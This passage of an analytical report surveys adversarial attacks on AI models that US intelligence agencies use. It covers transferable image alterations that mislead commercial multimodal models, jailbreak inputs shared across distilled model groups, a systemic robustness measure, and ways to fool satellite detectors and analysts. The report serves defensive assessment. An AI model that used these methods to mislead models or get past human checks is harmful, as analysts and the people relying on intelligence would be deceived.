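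All three teams tested GPT-5.4, so their results show how quickly attacks have improved against one model. The best success rate was 44.5 per cent in Yuan and colleagues' study (May 2026), 77.2 per cent in Nie and colleagues' (September) and 67.2 per cent in Jia and colleagues' (October). The set-up probably explains only a few points of the differences between these rates, because all three teams also ran the same older method for comparison, and it succeeded with 23, 29 and 22 per cent of pictures respectively.

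While a model on a sealed network goes uncorrected, adversaries keep getting better at finding its weaknesses with open models. If the Pentagon had tested GPT-5.4 in the spring with the best published method, it would have measured a little over half the attack success rate that researchers reached by the autumn.

Vendors' new releases have helped somewhat. Using the same method, Jia and colleagues misled GPT-5.5 with 69.6 per cent of pictures and the three versions of GPT-5.6 with 56 to 61 per cent. The success rate fell from 82.2 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6 per cent against Opus 5, but rose slightly against Gemini's Flash model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a picture and a sentence matched, and likewise found GPT-5 models more robust than GPT-4.1 models.

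In Qian and Kang's shopping test, altered product pictures misled GPT-4o 41 per cent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35 per cent. Agencies have since moved on to later models, so results on older ones are mainly of historical interest. The attacker in the test also had some knowledge of the screen layout.

Success rates also depend heavily on how many open encoders the attacker works from and how much each pixel may change. When Yuan and colleagues used one open encoder instead of three, their success rate dropped to 6 per cent on GPT-5.4, 23 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. This fits the theory, because an alteration that works on several encoders is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. When Nie and colleagues halved the permitted change to each pixel, average success across six models fell from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent. On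 Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it fell from 79.7 to 25 per cent.

The scoring also leaves room for doubt. In the August tests, the strongest method's average similarity score was 0.54, barely above the threshold for success, so a stricter threshold would probably lower the success rates considerably. GPT-4o was also the only judge, and it makes errors of its own. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) addresses this by using a judge with a different design from the model under test and showing it only the original picture and the model's answers, so that the alteration can't mislead the judge as well. Even with a stricter judge, the commercial models would still wrongly describe many pictures that researchers altered without access to the models' parameters.

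### Failed transfer

Two years earlier, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) had reported almost no transfer between multimodal models. The researchers tested more than 40 open-weight models, looking for images that would make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. Each image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Images that worked on eight models at once still failed on models outside the group.

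Schaeffer and colleagues found that the weakness was shared only by closely related models. In one experiment, four models started from identical parts and learned from overlapping data. An image made for one of them raised the others' scores for harmful answers from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent for the model it was made for. When the researchers trained a single model for longer, an image made for the early version gradually stopped working. But when they made images for eight models closely related to a target, the images worked almost as well on most targets as on those eight. The researchers said they had failed to find broad transfer, but did not claim that it doesn't exist.

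In the 2026 tests, each altered photograph only had to look like one other photograph to the encoder, whereas the 2024 images had to change how the language model behaved across many requests. If encoders have learned similar links between pictures and captions, they may misread a picture in the same way, but the language models behind them may still react differently to an unusual signal from the encoder.

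Gupta and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the 2024 failure. They return to the two networks that give identical outputs but represent inputs differently, and consider a change to the internal representation instead of the input. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, is again the cosine of an angle. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about

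√(2 / (π*H*)),

where *H* is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values this is about 0.012, so a change that does serious damage to one network does almost nothing to the other.

They then trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pictures worked about as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were made for, but changes to the internal values mostly failed to transfer. They argue that in many multimodal models a picture acts on the language model like a change to its internal values, because the encoder first converts the picture into such values. This would explain why the 2024 images didn't transfer. It would also fit the 2026 results if the photographs misled the encoders before the language models processed anything, but that explanation is an inference from separate studies.

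The methods had also improved. Yuan and colleagues tried four older methods on 100 of their pairs, and none misled a closed model more than 1 per cent of the time. Anyone using only those four in 2026 would have concluded that misleading pictures don't transfer to commercial models. Whether a search fails depends on the methods as well as the models, so an agency can't treat a failed search as a lasting guarantee.

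Some models are harder to mislead than others. The best method in Yuan and colleagues' study misled Google's open-weight Gemma 3 with 28 per cent of pictures, compared with 57 to 87 per cent for five other open models. Researchers can also harden an encoder by training it on misleading pictures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) kept the same language model and changed only the encoder. Pictures altered to mislead ordinary CLIP succeeded 35 per cent of the time on CLIP and 0 to 0.6 per cent of the time on three hardened encoders.

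At least two of those three are versions of CLIP that their makers deliberately kept close to the original, so a common ancestor doesn't guarantee transfer. Under the formula, hardening may reduce transfer by lowering the target's sensitivity or by turning its gradient in another direction. The test also allowed only a quarter as much change per pixel as the commercial tests, and larger changes might have worked better. Pictures made for one hardened encoder transferred more readily to the other hardened ones, so an agency that hardened all its models in the same way could give them a new shared weakness.

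### What laboratory pictures leave out

In the commercial tests, the model normally received the altered picture exactly as the researchers had saved it. Pictures that reach an agency have usually been processed first. Social networks compress photographs to save space, which discards fine detail and could remove the alteration, but compression alone gave weak protection in tests. Jia and colleagues tried 100 pairs on each of six commercial models and succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time without any processing and 80.3 per cent after ordinary JPEG compression. Smoothing the picture with a simple filter reduced success to 60.5 per cent, and a program trained to clean up altered pictures reduced it to 58.7 per cent. In Qian and Kang's shopping test, heavier compression lowered success from 82 to 72 per cent, and blurring lowered it to 68 per cent.

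Cropping and resizing may do more to weaken an attack. Software often cuts a large picture into pieces or shrinks it before passing it to a model, and an adversary may not know where it will cut. Jia and colleagues didn't test cropping. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations of a picture restored much of the accuracy of unprotected models, to a level comparable with hardened ones. In their test the attacker had full access to the model but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who expected them might do better.

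The tests also gave the attacker control over every pixel. A dockworker who posts a photograph has nearly that much control over the file, but a navy trying to mislead a satellite has much less, because the weather, the angle of view and the satellite's camera also affect the pixels. A success rate of 67 per cent on digital photographs is therefore weak evidence of how often painted decks would mislead even the same model.

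An adversary would usually want a more specific error than the one the researchers tested for. They paired photographs at random and counted a success when the descriptions shared a subject. A foreign navy might want a model to count two landing ships instead of five, or to overlook one ship in a crowded harbour. Such errors could be easier to produce than a description of a completely different scene, or harder, because the model must still describe the rest of the picture correctly. The researchers' test can't show which, because it scored only the general subject.

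Finally, a person may look at the picture. Jia and colleagues limited the changes so that the altered photograph would still resemble the original, but they did not test this on people. If the limit works as intended, an analyst who opens the file will see a full harbour and notice that the model has described an empty one. But in the port example, the analyst opens only two or three of the documents behind each summary, and so would not see most of the altered pictures.

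## How to count the weaknesses a group of models shares

Transfer tests measure how often an altered input misleads one particular model. If eight agencies use eight different models, an adversary also has to work out how many different inputs are needed to mislead most of them. The adversary can plant the same picture everywhere if one is enough, but if each model needs its own, they have to prepare and plant eight, and somebody may notice one of them. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a measure of this number, called systemic adversarial robustness (SAR).

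Existing measures don't show how many weaknesses a group of models shares. A model's failure rate is the share of test inputs that an adversary can alter to mislead that model. Suppose all six models in a group have a failure rate of 100 per cent. The same alteration to an input may mislead all six, or each model may need a different one. The failure rates are the same in both cases because testers attack each model separately.

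A transfer rate measures the share of the group that a single input misleads. Suppose the best input misleads three of the six models. A second input may mislead the other three, or each of them may need its own. The adversary needs two inputs in the first case and four in the second, although the transfer rate is the same.

### The definition

The calculation starts with one original input *x*, such as a photograph of a harbour, and a limit on how much the adversary may alter it. For each permitted altered version *x*′, *C*(*x*′) is the set of models it defeats. For a group of *M* models,

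SAR = (1/*M*) × min{ |*V*| : |⋃ *C*(*x*′)| ≥ (1 − *δ*)*M* }.

Here *V* is a collection of altered inputs, |*V*| is the number of inputs in it, and *δ* is the share of models the adversary can tolerate leaving undefeated. The symbol ⋃ combines the sets *C*(*x*′) for all inputs in *V*, counting each model once. SAR is the smallest number of inputs that together defeat all but a share *δ* of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. Researchers then average the result over many original inputs.

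Suppose a group has five models, A to E. One input defeats A, B and C, another defeats C and D, and no input defeats E. Both inputs are needed to defeat four of the five models, or 80 per cent, so SAR at 80 per cent is 2/5, or 0.4. The first input alone defeats 60 per cent, so SAR at 60 per cent is 1/5, or 0.2. No set of inputs defeats all five, so SAR at 100 per cent is 1 by definition.

A low SAR means the models share weaknesses. SAR can't fall below 1/*M*, which is 0.2 for five models and 0.125 for eight, so comparing groups of different sizes can be misleading.

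As with chance errors, using different models mainly protects an analyst who compares their answers. An adversary can mislead two agencies that each use a different model by finding a separate input to defeat each one, but needs a single input that defeats both models to mislead the analyst. Cohen and colleagues use a measure closer to the analyst's situation, the "conjunctive error", which is the chance that every model in a group gets the same input wrong. Their theory covers inputs that arrive by chance, whereas SAR covers inputs an adversary has chosen.

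### Why the published figures are estimates

Calculating SAR is a version of the set-cover problem, in which the task is to find the fewest sets from a given list that together contain every element. Here the elements are the models, and each set contains the models that one input defeats. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves every large case.

For eight models, a computer could easily solve this problem if it had the complete list of sets. But there are too many possible alterations to a document or picture to try them all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for one input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest.

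This approach, called greedy, can overcount. Suppose that among six models, one input defeats A, B and C, another defeats D, E and F, and a third defeats B, C, D and E. The greedy method picks the third input first because it defeats the most models, then needs the other two to defeat A and F, so it counts three inputs when the first two would have been enough. The search may also miss some effective inputs. Both errors make the count too high, so a group may share more weaknesses than its published SAR suggests.

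The researchers proved a limit on the overcount:

*k** ≤ *k̂* ≤ (1 + ln *τ* / *α*) *k**,

where *k** is the true number of inputs, *k̂* is the estimate and *τ* is the number of models the adversary has to defeat. The quality of the search is *α*. If *α* is 0.5, every input the search finds defeats at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would. With eight models, the estimate can be up to about 3.1 times the true number even if the search is perfect, and up to 5.2 times if *α* is 0.5. Nobody can measure *α* in a real search, so the formula doesn't supply a margin of error for the published figures.

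This also makes it harder to compare estimates from before and after further training. If the estimate falls, the models may share more weaknesses, or the search may just have become better at finding weaknesses they already shared. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the same trends with other search methods, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to explain their results.

### Digit classifiers

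The researchers first tested the measure on small models that read handwritten digits. They trained three groups of 20:

- The low-diversity group used one design and the same training data, and its members differed only in their random starting points.
- The medium-diversity group kept the design but varied the training samples and methods.
- The high-diversity group also mixed several designs.

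The high-diversity group had a much higher SAR than the others when each pixel could change by at most 5 per cent of the brightness range, and it still led with larger changes. It was also the most accurate, at 99.2 per cent against 98.0 and 98.3 for the others. Some of its designs may have been individually harder to mislead, so diversity may not explain the whole difference.

Next, the researchers trained the 20 high-diversity classifiers on 240,000 new images labelled by a separate teacher model. The number of inputs needed to mislead 17 of the 20 fell substantially, but testing the classifiers one at a time would have shown almost no change, because attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before. The shared teacher may not be the only cause of the drop, because the classifiers also learned from the same new images.

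### Language models before and after distillation

For language models, the researchers used one group of six, with five Qwen models and one Llama, and another of eight from five developers. They trained each group on material written by DeepSeek-R1 and then on material written by Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they estimated how many altered versions of each of 100 harmful requests an adversary would need to make the models comply.

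| Group and target | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all defeated | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, half defeated | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, all defeated | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, half defeated | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The figures are the average numbers of inputs needed to defeat every model in a group. Over the two stages, the average fell by 47 per cent for the six models and by 29 per cent for the eight. The six models' final average of 1.728 is possible only if a single wording defeated all six on at least a quarter of the requests.

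Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 did more damage to the group of eight and Claude did more to the group of six. Claude's material always came after DeepSeek-R1's, so the results don't show what effect it would have had alone.

The falls may also have causes other than shared weaknesses. The six original models were base models, which had no safety training, and learning to answer questions may have changed how readily they complied. Models that become easier to defeat individually will also share more weaknesses by chance. If an input has an independent probability of 0.3 of defeating each of six models, it defeats 1.8 of them on average, and this rises to 3.6 if the probability is 0.6.

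A test on ten smaller models suggests that individual weakening is not the whole explanation. After training on DeepSeek-R1's material, their SAR at 85 per cent fell by 15.0 per cent, while their individual robustness, the share of attacks each model resisted, fell by 5.3 per cent. SAR also fell sooner, with a significant drop after 5 per cent of one pass through the training material, compared with 15 per cent for individual robustness.

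### How distillation spreads a weakness

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce its teacher's answers, including wrong ones. In a simple demonstration from *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained a teacher on Shakespeare's text to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students picked up the error and made it more often when their training gave more weight to the teacher's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that distillation makes two language models process text more similarly and more likely to fail on the same inputs.

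Some inherited traits leave no obvious trace in the training material. In subliminal learning, a teacher model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for cats, to a student model trained on its answers, even when those answers have nothing to do with cats. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two don't need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. A tendency to misread doctored documents may not spread the way a preference for cats does, but an agency can't rule out an inherited weakness just by reading the training material.

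Distillation is also common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation from US models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a large Qwen model.

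The models on US classified networks have similar links. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its open-weight Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on one of them, describes training material generated by models from several other companies. An open-weight OpenAI model generated about 3.5 million worked programming solutions. DeepSeek's models generated 3.7 million answers to mathematics problems and translated training examples into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Models from MiniMax, Z.AI and Alibaba also contributed.

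According to Kelley, all four of those Chinese developers are among the six companies that US agencies accused in September of distilling Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. If the accusation is correct, Nemotron may have picked up traits second-hand from its American competitors, including some of the models also used on Maven. The Pentagon may run a different version of Nemotron with other teachers, and sharing a teacher doesn't prove that two models share a given weakness. Still, Emil Michael was describing the number of companies the Pentagon buys from when he told Breaking Defense (2026) that it wanted "diversity of supply". Nvidia and OpenAI count as two suppliers even though Nvidia trained a model on OpenAI's outputs.

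### How far the results apply to intelligence work

In the language-model tests, an attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. These tests didn't measure whether models misread evidence such as a forged letter. The digit tests are closer to that, but a satellite picture of a port is much more complicated than a handwritten digit.

In the main tests, the researchers also had full access to the models and could check whether each attempt worked. An adversary can do this with a downloaded copy of Nemotron but not with a closed model on a classified network, where some of the inputs it plants would probably fail. SAR counts only the inputs that work, so it understates the effort needed there.

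The tested models were research models, not the ones agencies use on classified networks. The models in the group of six had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion. The averages in the table therefore don't show how many inputs would defeat the models on Maven. The more important finding for agencies is that a group can become easier to defeat while tests of its individual members show little change.

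### Measuring SAR on an agency's own models

An agency would first need to list the exact model versions it runs, along with the instructions and tools its analysts use, because fine-tuning and other changes can affect which attack inputs work.

It would then need test documents and pictures with known correct answers, and a definition of failure that suits the task, such as a wrong count of ships or a missing "not" in a translation. It would also have to decide which changes an adversary could realistically make to each kind of source.

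Testers get the most reliable estimates when they have the models' weights. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that agencies using Palantir's new system will own the weights of their customised Nemotron models, so they could run full-access tests themselves. For closed models, the vendor would have to grant access or take part in the testing. Testers who can only send inputs and read the answers would probably miss more weaknesses, so their estimate would make the group look safer than it is.

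To compare two groups of models, the agency should search equally hard for weaknesses in both, preferably with several methods. It should also record each model's own failure rate, to separate shared weaknesses from individual ones. SAR gives every model equal weight, so an agency that sends 80 per cent of its work to one model might want to measure the share of its work, rather than the share of its models, that an adversary could affect.

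A team measuring SAR across several agencies would need access to all their models, and would end up with a collection of inputs known to defeat many of them at once. A foreign intelligence service would very much want that collection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plan to release their code but not the inputs they found, and an agency would have even more reason to keep its own inputs secret.

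## Commercial tools for satellite imagery and translation

An agency that lists only its language models will miss other models that an adversary can mislead. In the port example, a detection model counts the ships and a translation model turns the posts into English before the language model receives them. Agencies buy such tools from companies that also serve other customers. Detection models are much easier to check than translation models because any analyst can look at a picture again, while checking a translated post requires knowing the original language.

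### How software finds objects and changes

A satellite image is usually too large for a detection model to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. The model draws boxes around possible objects in each tile and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software drops boxes that score below a chosen threshold and uses the satellite's position to convert the rest into map coordinates. The analyst sees markers on a map and may never open the image.

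The choice of threshold matters most when an agency searches a large area. Suppose it searches a million tiles, of which 100 contain a landing ship. A model that finds 90 per cent of the ships and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other tiles will produce 90 correct markers and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about one marker in twelve is correct. If the analysts raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, they also miss more ships. An adversary may therefore be able to keep a landing ship off the map by slightly lowering its score, without making the model call it a barge.

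A cloud over the port also hides the ships, but the analyst can see the cloud. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI made a similar distinction about navigation at a conference in May 2026. He considered false data that a system trusts to be worse than no data.

Change detection compares two pictures of the same place from different dates. Software aligns them so that each pixel covers the same ground in both. A simple model then marks every pixel as changed or unchanged. A more informative kind, semantic change detection, also identifies what was there before and after. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, describe it as a combination of three maps. Two give the land cover on each date, and the third gives each pixel a 1 if it changed and a 0 if it didn't. For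 each date,

final label = land-cover label × change.

If a navy builds a pier, the model should report that water became concrete. If the change map has a 0 at the pier, the multiplication removes the pier from the result even though the model recognised the concrete. If the change map is right but the model mistook the earlier water for bare soil, an analyst may think the navy paved over land. The model can also report a change where nothing happened, which wastes analysts' time.

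### What the NGA buys

The main US buyer of these tools is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon. It produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is information from imagery, maps and other data about places. According to *National Security Space*, an August 2026 report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the National Reconnaissance Office buys commercial images, while the NGA buys commercial analytic products. Such a product may be a list of ships found by a company's model, in which case any mistakes by the model occur before the NGA receives the list.

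The NGA also runs its own detection models under the name Maven. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, and the NGA took over the imagery part in January 2023, according to the NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The models find and label objects in pictures and video and send the results to several other platforms. Many officials see such results in Palantir's similarly named Maven Smart System.

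The NGA's deputy director, Markham (2026), testified to Congress in March that NGA Maven had produced millions of detections and had more than 30,000 active users. A few weeks later, CSIS estimated that Palantir's platform had 80,000 users. The figures probably differ because they count users of different systems. NGA Maven also incorporates more than 40 tools from the armed services and regional commands. If two of those tools draw on the same detections, an officer who compares them is comparing the same model's output with itself.

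Commands told the NGA that Maven had cut the time needed to find an object by up to 80 per cent in some cases. Markham said that automated tools at the agency's regional data centres now do about 30 per cent of basic analytic work. These are the agency's own figures for speed and workload, and they don't measure how many objects the models miss.

The share of images that nobody opens will probably grow. The NGA's director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in April that the volume of data the agency takes in would more than triple by the 2032 financial year, and that analysts use Maven's detections to decide quickly what deserves attention. Some products already reach commanders without any human work. Freedberg (2025) reported that the agency puts a border around these reading "machine-generated GEOINT". The border is a sensible warning, but an officer who copies a ship count from such a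 product into a briefing may leave it out.

It is unclear how closely Maven's detectors resemble products sold to the public. Everforth ECS, a contractor that works on Maven, advertises models for optical and radar images and for video, and also offers tools made for the government (Everforth ECS, 2026). In May the NGA told companies that it would soon seek bids for a contract called GRAND CANYON, under which a supplier will develop, test and field AI models (NGA, 2026). A detector built under such a contract may have no commercial equivalent, although its maker could reuse public components or sell a related product.

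### Vendors that also serve other customers

The overlap with the commercial market is clearer in the NGA's Luno programme, which buys unclassified analysis from companies. The agency chose ten vendors for the first set of contracts, Luno A (NGA, 2024), and 13 for Luno B, including all ten from Luno A (NGA, 2025). Together the contracts let it spend up to $490 million over five years.

The vendors compete for individual orders. NGA (2025) had announced six by July 2025, and the trade press reported two later ones (Space War's *Military Space News*, 2025; Oxford, *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space*, 2026). Vantor is the new name of Maxar Intelligence, so the table combines their orders.

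| Company | Value of orders | What the NGA pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ursa Space Systems | $34.8 million | Alerts about objects that change or move, and a "global awareness tracker" | NGA |
| BlackSky | $24.4 million | Detection of aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars at chosen sites | NGA |
| Planet | $12.8 million | Monitoring of ships in the Asia-Pacific region | Space War |
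| Vantor | $8.8 million | Monitoring of objects and facilities, and global change detection | NGA, Oxford |
| NV5 Geospatial | $4.5 million | Information on human geography | NGA |
| Electromagnetic Systems | $3.6 million | Identification of features | NGA |

Weighted by the value of these orders, the effective number of suppliers is about 3.8. Supply is much less concentrated than it was in Maven when Claude powered all of its language-model features. But the suppliers are not entirely separate. Planet fulfils its order with SynMax's analytics platform, Theia, and Vantor's change detection uses other companies' satellites as well as its own. If two vendors buy the same image of a port, anything misleading in it reaches both.

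The companies' accounts suggest that their government and commercial work contribute to each other. Exterra JSC's *Vantor Wins NGA Luno B Contract* describes the change detection models for the NGA order as Vantor's proprietary technology, which can spot changes in buildings, roads and vegetation. Vantor (2025) wrote that its Luno A work had helped demonstrate capabilities behind its broader monitoring products. An adversary who studied those products might learn something about what the NGA receives. The companies' statements are promotional, though, and a company can sell two customers the same kind of service without giving them the same model.

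### The 2026 call for change detection

In the summer of 2026 the NGA asked companies for a tool to monitor the whole world for changes that affect its foundation data, the maps and measurements that underlie its other products, including charts for ships and aircraft. The agency receives hundreds of approved requests for such data each year. It also maintains products for more than 600 sites in 189 countries from which the United States might have to evacuate civilians. Detecting changes is still mostly manual, according to Washington Technology's *NGA wants ideas for automatically spotting changes in its geospatial data* (2026).

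Commercial tools can already compare two images of an airfield, but someone has to choose the airfield first. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) wants a tool that finds places that have changed on its own. According to MeriTalk, the tool should report the location, date, source and extent of each change, along with a confidence score.

This would change the consequences of a missed detection. An analyst already examining an airfield may notice a new hangar that the tool missed. If a global tool misses the hangar, nobody has a reason to look at the pictures. The confidence score won't necessarily help, since a model can give a wrong answer a high score, and a change it never reports has no score for an analyst to question.

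The change detection tool has to be unclassified, commercial and suitable for sharing with foreign partners. These conditions are reasonable for mapping work, and they let the agency benefit from a product that other customers have paid to improve. They also make it more likely that outsiders can study the product. NGA's *Foundation GEOINT (FG) Change Detection (CD) Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* says the agency will first check whether it can afford a proposal, then rate its technical feasibility, responsiveness to the problem, compatibility with existing rules and usefulness to staff. Resistance to deliberate deception is not a separate factor, although evaluators could consider it under one of the others.

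The call doesn't show that the NGA has bought such a system. The agency had no money available for it when it posted the notice on 23 June, and warned that it might make no awards. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026) reported a request in March for systems that extract features such as roads from imagery and maps. That was a request for information, an earlier step than a purchase, so it doesn't show that the agency bought those systems either.

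The public record covers the NGA's mapping and unclassified monitoring more fully than the models it uses to search for missiles or submarines. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) reported, for example, that when the agency asked companies about future analytic technologies in July, it posted the details only on a classified website. The proportion of commercial products could be quite different in this more sensitive work.

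SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported that much of the NGA's AI work takes place on classified systems, but that the agency increasingly depends on commercial technology. Markham told the May conference that the NGA has "neither the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch.

 

### Labels, training pictures and open models

Even detectors from different companies can have parts in common, such as their training data. A detection model learns from pictures in which people have marked the objects. The NGA has been preparing to spend more than $700 million on this labelling, probably over several years. Worldwide spending on labelling was an estimated $800 million two years before the agency announced the plan. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reports that Frank Whitworth,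 the agency's director at the time, counted labelling among the areas that needed more investment in March 2025.

One of the agency's labelling contractors, Enabled Intelligence, says it maintains an accuracy standard of 95 per cent. If the errors in the remaining 5 per cent are scattered, a model trained on many thousands of pictures will mostly average them out. But if the labellers consistently mark one class of landing ship as a barge, every model trained on those labels will tend to do the same, whichever company builds it.

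Automation could make such errors more consistent. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reported in August that Seekr would supply AI agents to speed up both labelling and quality checks. If the agents that label a picture and the agents that check it rely on similar models, the checks may miss the mistakes that matter most. People who check a sample without seeing the agents' answers would be more likely to find those mistakes.

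Developers may also train on the same images. The NGA runs an unclassified "data lake" where people from government, companies and universities can build and train models. According to NGA (2025), it contains 1.4 million images from sources including BlackSky, Planet and the radar satellite companies Capella and ICEYE. Sharing the collection saves a lot of money, and small companies could hardly afford that many images themselves. But the models that depend on it may all share its gaps.

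Geospatial foundation models increase this sharing. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) describes how large providers do the expensive initial training on huge collections of satellite data, and specialists then fine-tune the resulting model for particular tasks. If two companies fine-tune the same model, one to find ships and the other to find new buildings, their products will look unrelated but process images in similar ways.

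Some of these models are open. NASA developed Prithvi with IBM and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and extended it to global data in December 2024. IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI* describes a second model, TerraMind, which IBM released in 2025 with the European Space Agency and Jülich. Their usefulness for intelligence depends partly on the resolution of their training images. If each pixel covers 30 metres of ground, a 150-metre landing ship is only five pixels long, which is enough to detect it but probably not to identify it.

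No intelligence agency appears to have said publicly that it uses Prithvi or TerraMind. The nearest connection is through contractors. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced GeoNeMo, an open toolkit for adapting foundation models to satellite data. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) lists Leidos, MITRE and Planet among the organisations exploring agents built with the toolkit. Planet supplies the NGA, and the other two do extensive government work. But exploring a toolkit does not mean using it in a product, or selling that product to an agency.

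Many researchers and companies also build ordinary detectors from the same few public designs, such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which anyone can download with parameters already trained on everyday photographs. The NGA's public description of Maven doesn't name the designs behind its detectors. An adversary might correctly guess that at least one of them is based on a public design, but would have no easy way to confirm it.

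### Tests on overhead pictures

Researchers have misled models of every type that the NGA is known to buy or develop, though usually under conditions that favour the attacker. Yu and colleagues tested six change detection models on four collections of images, digitally altering one or both images in each pair by small amounts. The final result could be badly wrong even when the map of changed places stayed fairly accurate, so an analyst might look in the right place and still get a false account of what had happened there.

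Altering the picture from one date could also corrupt the model's labels for the other date. An adversary can't alter an old picture that is already in an agency's archive, but a misleading new picture may change how the model labels the old one when it processes the two together. An agency could limit this by storing the labels the model gives the old picture when processing it alone, and comparing them with the labels it gives later.

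Yu and colleagues found that attacks made for one change detection model worked much less well on another, which is encouraging for an agency whose detector is private. However, they tested direct transfer, and attacks on multimodal models also transferred poorly until researchers developed methods specifically for transfer. Yu and colleagues also note that researchers have begun to use pretrained models as surrogates when they attack specialised remote-sensing systems. This research will become more relevant to agencies if they adopt products based on open geospatial models.

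Multimodal models are a newer concern for the NGA. SpaceNews described them as a key area of development at the agency, which wants to combine optical, radar and infrared images with text reports. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered overhead images using only public image encoders, then showed them to models whose parameters the attack did not use. The images steered both general-purpose models and GeoChat, an assistant built for remote sensing, towards a false description chosen in advance. Specialising a model in satellite images evidently doesn't remove the weakness by itself.

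Overhead images are nevertheless harder to attack this way than ordinary photographs. Fu and colleagues explain that a model has to combine small details with the layout of the whole scene, and that models differ considerably in how they do this. An alteration that works against one set of encoders may therefore fail against another. The success rates that researchers measured on commercial models with everyday photographs may not hold for satellite images.

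All of these tests also let the attacker edit the digital file, whereas a foreign navy would have to change the physical scene. The outdoor evidence is older and concerns vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) found that physical changes could mislead a model that detects cars in aerial images, and concluded that the threat was realistic. The effect depended on light, weather, season and distance to the camera.

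A year later, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that these attacks posed no serious threat to the models of the time. Attacks that succeeded on digital pictures were very difficult to reproduce outdoors. The study tested a wider range of camera angles, lighting and apparent vehicle sizes than earlier work usually did. Some of its evaluations were qualitative, so it is better evidence that the attacks were fragile than of how often they failed.

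The two studies are consistent if physical attacks work under the conditions they were designed for and weaken quickly when those conditions change. Later work also suggests this. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory, tested three detector designs. Changes that would be more practical on a real vehicle tended to mislead the detectors less.

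Fragile attacks are a particular problem for an adversary whom satellites photograph repeatedly. Suppose a disguise misleads the detector in 60 per cent of pictures. If the pictures were independent trials, the disguise would have a 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, chance of working five times in a row. The real figure would be higher, because consecutive pictures often have similar light and the detector has the same weakness each time. Still, an agency that compares a week of pictures has a clear advantage over one that relies on a single pass.

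Radar offers another check because it records how surfaces reflect radio waves instead of how they look. A change to a ship's appearance in daylight may have little effect on its radar image. Researchers have also designed attacks on radar recognition models, but an adversary would have to make an attack work on both kinds of sensor at once. Vantor's order for the NGA combines optical and radar satellites.

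None of this research shows how often a disguised ship would get past the NGA's own detectors. Those detectors are newer than the ones in the outdoor tests and could be harder to fool, but attack methods have also improved. An adversary can also use older methods of concealment, such as a covered dock, which hides a ship from every optical detector, however many different ones an agency buys.

### How a mistranslation gets through

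An analyst who doubts a ship count can open the image and count again, but an analyst who doesn't know the source language can't check a translation against the original. Unless someone who knows the language gets involved, every later step depends on the English version.

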